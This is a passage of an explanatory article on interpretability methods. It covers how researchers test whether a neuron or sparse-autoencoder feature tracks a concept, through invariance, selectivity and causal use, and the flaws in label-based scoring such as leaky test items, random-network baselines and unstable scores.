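# Testing whether an internal unit tracks a concept through invariance rather than labels

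## What it means for a unit to track a concept

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model computes an output from an input. Researchers often report that some quantity inside a model "represents" a concept, such as dogs, the French language, or errors in computer code. They usually support this by comparing the quantity with labels. They gather inputs that people or another model have marked as containing the concept, and show that the quantity is large on those inputs and small on the rest. In another family of tests, which doesn't use labels, researchers change the input or the model itself and record what happens to the response.

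### Activations, neurons and SAE features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list. A neuron is one position in such a list. In an image model, one neuron might have a high activation whenever a face appears in the picture. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, by Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, uses this example to explain invariance. The neuron's activation should stay high as the picture rotates. Many image models also have channels, in which one learned filter runs over every position in the picture. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate list of activations for each one.

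Single neurons are often poor candidates for tracking single concepts. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) explains that a network with fewer neurons than independent concepts cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so concepts spread over several neurons and neurons take part in several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo this mixing by rewriting the model's activations as a few active features drawn from a large set. In the worked example of *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model that sorts news articles by topic has 768 activations per token. The SAE turns them into 6,144 features, of which only 8 may be active at once.

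The arithmetic is simple. Write x for the list of activations. In the design that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, feature i has the activation

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i),

where w_i is a learned list of weights and b_i a learned constant. Each feature also has a direction of its own, and adding up the directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, should give back something close to x. Training penalises the error in this reconstruction and also the total amount of activation, so most features sit at zero on most tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. One feature has its highest activations almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

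A unit can be a neuron, a channel or an SAE feature. An activating example is an input on which a unit's activation exceeds a stated threshold. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature is only weakly active, the text is often about other monuments or other San Francisco landmarks, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. Both observations can be correct, because strong activations may reliably occur on text about the bridge but be rare. A claim about what activates a unit is therefore incomplete unless it states the activation level.

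### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that a unit tracks concept C combines three claims, any of which can be false. Invariance means that the unit responds whenever C is present, whatever form C takes. Selectivity means that the unit does not respond when C is absent. Use means that the model relies on the unit as a signal of C, so altering the unit changes the output as a change in C would.

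An SAE feature for errors in code illustrates evidence for invariance, selectivity and use. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt", and the feature became active on the misspelling. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero, which supports invariance. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence giving walking directions, which supports selectivity because it shows that the feature doesn't respond to typos in general. When they forced the feature to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. These results are good evidence that the model uses the feature. The evidence for invariance is weaker because it rests on a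 modest number of chosen cases, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features respond to other kinds of error.

That imbalance is common. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a feature fires reliably on text that matches its description than whether the text it fires on matches that description. As a basic check on one feature, they took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language.

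These claims can fail in several ways. One is polysemanticity, where a unit responds to two or more unrelated concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the example of a unit activated by both tigers and cars. If every tiger activates the unit, the invariance claim for "tiger" holds, but the selectivity claim is false because cars activate it too. In their terms, a unit detects a concept if every instance activates it, and separates the concept if, in addition, nothing else activates it. They add that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary. The inputs that activate a unit always form some set, and calling the unit polysemantic means that people have no single concept for that set.

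A narrow unit, by contrast, responds to only some instances of the concept it is said to track, so it can be perfectly selective and still fail on invariance. SAEs produce narrow units through feature absorption, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a general feature failing to fire because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. For instance, an animal feature might not fire on dogs because a separate dog feature has absorbed its direction. Its activating examples would all be animals, so looking only at those examples would not reveal that it misses dogs.

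A spurious unit responds to something that merely accompanies the concept, such as grass in pictures of dogs. A grass unit is active for an empty lawn and inactive for a dog on a sofa, so it violates both selectivity and invariance. But neither failure can be observed in a collection of photographs where every dog stands on grass and no other picture contains any. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a researcher looks for a brain response to ripeness using apples that are red when ripe and green when unripe. With only these apples, the researcher cannot distinguish a response to ripeness from a response to colour.

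Their formulas make the trap exact. Let s be the concept of interest (ripeness), n some other property (colour) and r the response. H(s) is the uncertainty about s, and I(s;r) is the amount by which knowing r reduces it. Pohl and colleagues define

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

invariance to n = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s),

where the bar means "with s held fixed". Take a response that signals colour and nothing else, and let half the apples be ripe. When colour and ripeness always go together, H(s), H(r) and I(s;r) all equal one bit, so sensitivity and specificity both come out at a perfect 1. Invariance comes out as 1 minus 0/0, which is undefined: with ripeness fixed, neither colour nor the response varies at all. Now take a variety in which colour is independent of ripeness. Sensitivity and specificity drop to 0, and because colour explains all the variation that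 remains at a given ripeness, so does invariance. The response is the same in both cases, and only the apples have changed. No amount of further data from the original variety would have exposed the error.

These terms correspond roughly to the claims above. Sensitivity and invariance together concern whether a unit responds to every form of the concept, and specificity concerns whether it responds to anything else. Pohl and colleagues add functionality, which corresponds to the claim about use. A brain area may carry information about ripeness only because activity spills into it from a neighbouring area, and later processes might not use that information. They regard direct intervention on the response as particularly valuable evidence because use is causal, and observation can never rule out an unrecorded common cause.

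Four label-free tests bear on the three claims:

| Test | What the researcher does | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-preserving changes | Rotates, paraphrases or otherwise alters the input while the concept stays, and checks that the response stays too | Invariance |
| Coherence score | Measures how similar the unit's activating examples are to one another | Selectivity, though only against mixtures: pictures of grass resemble one another very well |
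| Counterfactual edit | Adds or removes the concept in one input and alters nothing else | Selectivity when the concept goes, invariance when it arrives |
| Ablation | Sets the unit to zero or to an ordinary value during a run and compares outputs | Use |

### Why a constant unit is perfectly invariant

Write f(x) for a unit's activation on input x, and let G be a set of changes. If g is one of them, g·x is the changed input. The unit is invariant under G when

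f(g·x) = f(x)

for every x and every g in G. With G as the set of rotations up to 15 degrees, the equation requires that no such rotation alter the activation. With G as a set of paraphrases, it requires the same of rewording. Exact equality is usually too much to ask of a trained network, so practical tests ask instead whether the response stays above a threshold, or close to where it was.

A unit that gives the same output on every input meets this definition. If f(x) = c for every x, then f(g·x) = c = f(x), whatever G contains. In *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015) call such solutions trivial and therefore add selectivity as a second requirement. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65 percent of the features, some 22 million, were inactive on all ten million tokens in a sample, so they were invariant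 over that sample to paraphrase and to every other transformation.

Anselmi and colleagues call a representation selective if two inputs share it only when one is a transformed version of the other. This is stricter than a single unit needs. A unit that tracks dogs may give zero to both a teapot and a car, so here it only has to be inactive when the concept is absent. Goodfellow and colleagues build a similar safeguard into their score. They divide the rate at which a unit fires on transformed versions of the inputs that activate it most by the rate at which it fires on random inputs, and set the threshold so that the random rate is about 1 percent. A unit that keeps firing under every transformation then scores 100, and one that fires on everything scores 1.

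### From Pitts and McCulloch to the Halle Berry neurons

The idea predates deep learning by decades. Pitts and McCulloch (1947), in *How We Know Universals*, asked how a network of nerve cells could recognise a square wherever it appears in the visual field, or a chord at any pitch. They wanted networks that give one output for all the inputs that share a figure. Their simplest construction takes any measurement f, applies it to all N transformed versions of the input, and averages:

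F(x) = (1/N) × the sum of f(g·x) over every g in G.

*Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) uses modern notation to give the one-step proof that F is invariant. Replacing x with a transformed input h·x changes each term of the sum from f(g·x) to f(g·h·x). If G is a group (a set of changes that can be combined and undone without leaving the set), then as g runs through G, g·h also takes each value in G exactly once. The sum therefore has the same N terms in a different order, and the average is unchanged. Paraphrases do not form a group in any tidy sense, so this construction does not carry over to them, though the definition of invariance does.

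Dehghani also warns that averaging can discard information the task needs. Let f be the brightness of the top-left pixel and G all the shifts of the picture, with pixels that leave one edge returning at the opposite one. Averaging f over G gives F, the average brightness of the picture. F is invariant to position, but it is also the same for a square and a circle of equal area. Pitts and McCulloch had already written that completely characterising a figure requires many such averages, each from a different f.

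In 1959 Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. According to Dehghani, they looked for a stimulus that drove a fibre strongly, then varied its properties to learn which one was essential. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, Lettvin proposed the "grandmother cell" in the 1960s, a cell that would respond to the sight of one familiar person, and Konorski independently proposed similar "gnostic" cells. Both proposals were hard to test until surgeons began placing fine electrodes in the brains of patients with epilepsy.

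In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures, then showed three to eight different views of the subject of each picture that had driven a cell. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry". It did not respond to other images of Catwoman. Of 993 recorded signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those were invariant to a particular person, animal, building or object. A signal counted as invariant if it distinguished views of its subject from all other pictures better than it distinguished any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures from the rest.

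The team warned against reading this as evidence of one cell per concept. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object, although six of those eight combined signals from several neurons, which makes mixed responses unsurprising. The sessions tested only a tiny part of what a person can see. The Jennifer Aniston cell from the same study also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*.

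Later recordings show that a highly selective cell is not necessarily invariant. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 cells each responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 also responded to the written name. Changes of context seem to matter less. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* reports that 97 percent of cells responding to a person or place kept the same response when that person or place appeared in a different story.

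Researchers disagree about what these cells track, and some hold that they follow visual resemblance rather than meaning. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reply that the study behind this view showed each picture only once and used a low threshold for counting a response. Quian Quiroga has a stake in the matter, but the responses to written names are hard to explain by visual resemblance alone, because the words "Halle Berry" look nothing like her. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also show a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone. They read this as an association the patient had learned, whereas someone who knew only the two names would call the cell polysemantic.

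### What "label-free" means

A test is label-free here when nobody has to annotate individual inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues choose starting pictures based on the unit's activations, then alter them by a fixed rule, such as a small rotation, without anyone recording what the pictures show. A label-based score, by contrast, needs a human annotation of each input or a written description of the unit. Researchers can therefore run an invariance test on a unit that has no name. A high score then shows that something stable under rotation drives the unit, but does not identify what it is.

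Someone still has to judge which changes preserve the concept. Rotation, for example, can turn a 6 into a 9, and *Emergence of Selective Invariance in Hierarchical Feed Forward Networks* (2017) argues for this reason that a researcher must choose the range of a transformation with care. In the 2005 recordings, one signal responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted them as a single landmark and the response as invariant. If they had gone by the buildings' real names, they would have counted the same recording as a response to two different things.

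## How label-based scores work and where they mislead

Most label-based scores compare two lists. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 existing methods into this form. The first list, a, holds the unit's activation on each item (a picture, pixel or token) in a test set. The second, c, records whether the concept is present in each item, usually as 1 or 0. The score is a function s(a, c) that is high when the lists agree. Methods differ in where c comes from, which items they include and which function they use, and any of these choices can introduce errors.

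### Overlap with annotated image regions

In the first widely used version, people supplied c. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several annotated image collections into one dataset, Broden, in which most pictures have a label for every pixel. The labels cover objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and the team tested each channel of an image model against 1,197 of them.

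For each channel they first found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all pictures. They then enlarged the channel's activation map to the size of the picture and marked every pixel above that level. Call the marked pixels M and the pixels that people labelled with the concept L. The score is the intersection over union,

IoU = (number of pixels in both M and L) / (number of pixels in M or L or both),

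with both counts running over the whole dataset. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. If several concepts passed, Bau and colleagues kept only the one with the highest score.

The cut-off is as low as 0.04 because a channel marks only about 0.5 percent of pixels. A concept that covers 10 percent of them therefore cannot give an IoU above 0.05, even if every marked pixel lies inside it. But a low cut-off also lets in units that respond to more than one concept. Suppose that half of a channel's marked pixels fall on cars and half on tigers, and that cars cover 0.5 percent of all pixels. The overlap with cars is then 0.25 percent and the union 0.75 percent, so the IoU is 0.33, about eight times the cut-off. Because only the top label is kept, the channel is recorded as a car detector and its response to tigers is left out. Bau and colleagues also point out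 that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly, even if it responds only to that concept.

The method was still useful for comparing networks. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of one layer with random mixtures that preserved the layer's information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Single channels are therefore better candidates for concepts than arbitrary directions. Human raters accepted 71 percent of the labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 percent of labels written by other people. In the first layer they accepted only 37 percent, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found there.

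### Confirming a label on new images

Concept induction draws on a much larger vocabulary. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to the 64 neurons in a late layer of a network that classifies scenes. For each neuron, they collected the pictures that activated it to at least 80 percent of its maximum and those that activated it to 20 percent or less. A logic program then searched a hierarchy of about 2 million classes, taken from Wikipedia, for a class that fits the objects in the first group but not those in the second. This label is only a hypothesis, so they searched Google Images for it and ran the new pictures through the network. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80 percent of these pictures activated the neuron at all, regardless of how often other pictures did.

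Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure on a second collection of scene photographs and confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons. One of them, neuron 0, labeled "snowy mountain", fired on 95 percent of the target images but also on 53 percent of the images retrieved for other labels.

Whether neuron 0's label is right depends on the activation level. On a further sample, its median activation was 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for everything else, so most of its firing on other images is weak. A strong response is decent evidence of a snowy mountain, but a response just above zero is almost no evidence. Other confirmed labels are harder to defend. The "cars" neuron fired on 98 percent of its targets and 73 percent of other images, with median activations of 1.58 and 1.03, and a statistical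 test found no significant difference between the two groups. The same was true of two more of the 32 confirmed neurons.

A stricter activation threshold reduces false positives. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, report a skyscraper neuron that fires on 55 percent of pictures without skyscrapers. It exceeds 20 percent of its maximum activation on 22 percent of those pictures, and 40 percent of its maximum on 1 percent. Requiring three skyscraper neurons to exceed the 20 percent level on the same picture lowers the false-positive rate from 22 to 3 percent. A stricter threshold also misses more skyscrapers, so anyone who reports either the false-positive rate or the miss rate needs to report both at the same threshold.

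They mistakenly treat the stray rate as the chance that a detection is wrong. A "buffet" neuron exceeds 20 percent of its maximum on 12.4 percent of pictures without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12.4 percent of detections at this level are wrong. But the chance of error is the share of activations that come from pictures without a buffet. When a concept is rare, even a small stray rate can produce more false detections than true ones. Suppose that 100 pictures in 10,000 show a buffet and the neuron responds to 84 of them. It also responds to about 1,225 of the other 9,900, so 94 percent of its detections are wrong.

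### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Text has no pixel masks, and no fixed vocabulary covers what a language model might respond to. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had a language model supply both the concept and the list c. One model looks at passages that activate the unit and writes a description. A second model, the simulator, reads only the description and a set of passages, and predicts the unit's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between true activations a and predictions p,

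r = Σ(a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √[Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(p_t − p̄)²],

where t runs over all tokens of all passages and the bars mean averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means no linear relation. Doubling every prediction, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves r unchanged, so the simulator has to get only the relative sizes right.

Most units don't activate on most text, so a purely random sample would contain few activating examples. Bills and colleagues therefore combined the passages that activated the unit most strongly with random ones. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes interpretability software, objects that this makes simulation "biased toward recall", meaning that a description scores well for covering the activating examples and loses hardly any score for covering too much. A simulator could mark the word "stop"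 in every context, even though the unit responds to it in only some, and still reach a high correlation.

Simulation also takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that take less. In detection, a language model reads the description and several whole passages, then picks out the passages on which the unit should be active. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. In one version of detection, EleutherAI draws activating examples from each tenth of the activation range and adds twenty random passages on which the unit is inactive.

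A common summary of the answers is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of activating examples answered "yes" + share of non-activating examples answered "no").

Answering "yes" to everything scores 0.5, as does guessing. As a detector of snowy mountains, neuron 0 would score ½ × (0.95 + 0.47) = 0.71, a more realistic figure than 95 percent.

Typical scores are somewhat higher than that. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports medians of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Most of the errors are activating examples that the description failed to cover. The descriptions were based on the strongest examples, which often belong to only one or a few languages, while the test also included weaker ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that scores rise significantly when the model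 that writes the description sees examples from the whole range of activations.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Whether a score can catch a bad label depends heavily on the function s. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that fires on the first three of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right label is "pet". The share of activating pictures that the label covers is perfect for "pet", but also for "animal". The share of labelled pictures that activate the unit is perfect for both "pet" and "dog". The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so it is the only one of the three scores that picks out the right label.

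Oikarinen and colleagues call the first share recall and the second precision. Dalal and colleagues swap the terms because they treat the neuron as a detector of the label, rather than the label as a predictor of the neuron. The 80 percent rule of concept induction applies to the second share and would confirm "dog" for the pet unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues used this example to build two checks for any score, both of which alter a unit's correct label list. The missing-labels check deletes half of the 1s at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels check turns random 0s into 1s until there are twice as many 1s, which imitates a label that is too broad. A usable score should fall by more than 0.001 in both checks, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested 18 scores on vision and language models, and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The table gives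 the share of real units for which the score fell.

| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activating inputs that the label covers | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of labelled inputs that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, strongest plus random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, random inputs only | 99.4% | 99.9% |
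| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed every test: correlation on random inputs, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Simulation with its usual sampling failed, as did balanced accuracy.

Because many units fire rarely, balanced accuracy can stay high even when a label is far too broad. For example, if a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and a label covers those 10 plus 10 others, half of the inputs the label covers are wrong, and the IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. But 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive inputs still count as correct, so balanced accuracy drops only to 0.9995. A detection test with twenty random inactive inputs would probably miss the error too. It has about a 2 percent chance of including any of the 10 mislabelled inputs, and if it includes none, the label looks flawless.

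Only a score that passes the missing-labels check will reliably detect a label that is too narrow, such as "cars" for a polysemantic unit that responds to both tigers and cars. The extra-labels check covers labels that are too broad, such as "birds" for a unit that responds only to birds in flight. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose concept is already known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They measured how consistently each score ranked right labels above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation on random inputs did best, at 0.88, while the same correlation with the usual simulation sampling reached 0.66. Part of the weakness of language-model scores therefore comes from a poor choice of inputs and formula, both of which can be changed.

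### High scores without the description

Even a good scoring formula can mislead if the test items reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, analysed the fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website that stores SAE features with their descriptions and scores. The sample covers 500 random features of the language model GPT-2 small and 1,001 scoring runs. The language models that did the scoring averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached 0.979.

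The way the software builds the items explains this. It cuts each activating example to a window of 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91 percent of cases. It then marks every token with at least 0.3 of the window's maximum activation, which nearly always includes the ninth. Non-activating examples have no peak, so the software marks random positions instead. But it resets its random-number generator each time, so it keeps picking the same positions, which almost never include the ninth. It also marks more tokens in these examples, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in the activating ones. A rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969.

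Neuronpedia kept the text, the activations and the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the program code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. If the positions in the non-activating examples were truly random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage. The result for the rule that counts marks is safer because that rule does not use positions.

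Newer software still gives away the answer, but through a different cue. Later runs on Gemma 2 use long windows in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the centre rule's score drops to 0.552. Counting marks still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, though this comparison covers only 12 features. In the current version of EleutherAI's program, every non-activating example has a mark at one fixed position, and a rule that checks for it scores 0.978. These particular rules can't be applied to detection, because it shows passages without marks.

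Simulation has a different leak. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five most activating passages first. On 400 neurons, predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations from the descriptions reached 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it cannot have exploited it. The comparison matters for another reason: a simulator can earn much of the available correlation by knowing which passages are active, without any idea which word is responsible. Chen separates the two with an identity,

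r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂.

r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Only the first term requires some knowledge of tokens. A predictor that knew only each passage's true average would score exactly η, which is 0.288 on these neurons.

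It is unclear whether the language models that scored the fuzzing items used the cue. Chen found only 16 items per scorer in which the ninth-token rule and the right answer disagree. The scorers answered most of these correctly, but 16 items are too few to settle the question. The scorers also did somewhat better on features where counting marks works well, which might mean that they used the count, or only that some features are easier than others.

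Chen also did not show that the position cue changes which features score best. A commercial scoring model, Jev, simulated 49 features on the stored windows and again on text cut at random places. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The stored-window scores correlated less strongly, at 0.51, with how much position alone revealed. By the criterion fixed in advance, this is no evidence that the cue harmed the ranking. But the criterion was insensitive, since in Chen's test on artificial scores it did not detect the position cue every time until the cue made up 70 percent of the mixture. The overall score level did fall, from 0.478 on the stored windows to 0.331 on the randomly cut text. Longer windows and a different mix of passages may account for part of that drop.

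Constructing the test items better can remove these cues. On the text cut at random places, guessing the centre token scores 0.003. Jev scores 0.331 there with the right description and 0.013 with another feature's description, so it must be using the description's content. For the marks, Chen proves that when each non-activating example copies the marks of a random activating one, every rule based on marks alone has an expected balanced accuracy of ½. Nobody has yet scored such items. In the meantime, Chen recommends accompanying every score with the best result a rule can get on the same items without the description.

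### High scores for random networks

Even a carefully built test can give high scores to units that no training has shaped. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. One version was the model before its first training step. In another, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A third kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input) and randomised the rest. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token produced a different input every time.

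They then sampled 100 features per SAE, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, and only the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored visibly lower than the trained ones, so the problem grows with model size.

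The random networks score well because their features are easy to describe. A random network still turns the same token into the same activations, apart from the influence of context. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on one word, and "fires on this word" describes it correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread increases from layer to layer in the trained model, as expected if later features are more abstract, but stays low in the random models.

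Heap and colleagues also use a small calculation to explain how an SAE could find sparse structure in a random network. Suppose a token's embedding is x = Dz + noise, where D is a matrix and z is a vector of many concepts, only a few of which are active. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z + W · noise. This has the same form as before, with WD in place of D, so the multiplication preserves the sparse structure of language and an SAE can still recover it. In further toy experiments, random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in real models.

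The scorer is right that the descriptions of the random features are accurate, but an accurate description doesn't show that the network learned the concept. A spread measure, or a comparison with a random network, can show that a whole set of features is no better than chance, but the score alone cannot. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't imply that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

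### The same feature with a different score

Judging one unit also requires that its score stay roughly the same when someone repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for SAE features of Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description with its meaning held constant. Their main statistic, the intraclass correlation, is

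ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

An estimate near 1 means that a feature's score stays about the same when the conditions change, and an estimate near 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By convention, values under 0.5 are considered poor. Each cell lists the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

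| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The second row is the most worrying. A new draw from the same text collection should barely change the scores, yet the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the best ten on another about as much as chance would predict. A different collection can change a score for good reason, since a feature for computer code rarely activates on Wikipedia. Fuzzing has a further weakness, because its scores shift even when only the wording of the description changes.

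Averages hide this variation in individual scores. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections while the scores of individual features rose and fell. A mean over hundreds of features may be steady even when each feature's score is mostly noise, but a claim that a particular unit tracks a particular concept depends on that unit's own score. The noise also makes types of SAE harder to compare. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent.

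van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model and one layer per network, so the exact figures may not carry over. They also tested only whether scores repeat, and a score can repeat perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Of all the faults so far, this is probably the easiest to reduce: score each feature on several independent draws, average, and report how far the draws disagree.

### What better scoring cannot repair

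With those repairs, a label-based score is a good test of whether a given description predicts when a unit fires. It can be computed for millions of features, a scale that experiments on the model's behaviour do not yet reach. It also supplies a name, which an invariance test alone does not. Three problems remain even if the formula, the items and the sampling are as good as they can be.

The first follows from the form s(a, c). When dogs and grass always appear together in the test set, the label lists for "dog" and "grass" are identical, so every score of this form gives both labels the same value. Switching from balanced accuracy to correlation changes that value but cannot separate the labels. Only inputs that contain one without the other can separate them, as with the red apples of Pohl and colleagues.

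A high score also does not show that the unit tracks one concept. If a unit responds to exactly tigers and cars, the description "tigers or cars" would correctly get a perfect score under every formula in the table above, because it predicts the activations. Checking whether tigers and cars belong together requires a test of the activating examples themselves, such as intruder detection, where a judge has to find the one example that does not belong.

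Agreement between activations and labels also doesn't show whether a network uses a feature. The random Pythia networks have features with accurate descriptions, yet they predict text very poorly, so those features serve no ability that the network has. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, found a related gap in networks that classify photographs of crops. Earlier work had ranked five datasets by how well networks could classify the pictures from patches that show mostly background. In the cassava dataset, where reliance on background was high, only 19 percent of the tested pairs of neuron and visual property held up on new images, the lowest rate of the five. Sugarcane, with moderate reliance, had the highest rate at 41 percent. If neuron labels revealed reliance on background, one might expect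 more confirmed properties on those patches in the datasets where reliance was strongest.

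## Choosing the inputs and the null baseline before testing

A label-free test replaces the list of labels with decisions about inputs. Before looking at any activations, the researcher writes down which changes to an input should leave the unit's response unchanged, which should alter it, and what population the inputs come from. For a unit said to track the "for" loop in Python, renaming the loop's variable should make no difference, while moving the word "for" into a comment should remove the response. The population might be all public Python code or only short functions. The researcher also needs a null baseline, the score the test gives when there is nothing to find.

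Choosing the inputs before testing matters because a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the input population. Someone who has already seen the activations can usually find a population in which the favoured meaning holds.

### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked up the sentences that most strongly activate single neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song means, those from Wikipedia reported historical events with dates, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Each collection alone suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but across four collections the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They attribute this partly to the collections occupying separate regions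 of BERT's activation space. The top sentences from each collection therefore come from different regions, and sentences within a region resemble one another regardless of the neuron.

Image models have the same problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on 123 neurons of a scene classifier, using a different annotated image collection each time. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labelled a pool-table detector with the first collection and a horse detector with the second. Some of these neurons may be polysemantic, but the label from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other.

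### Templates, corpus samples and declared distributions

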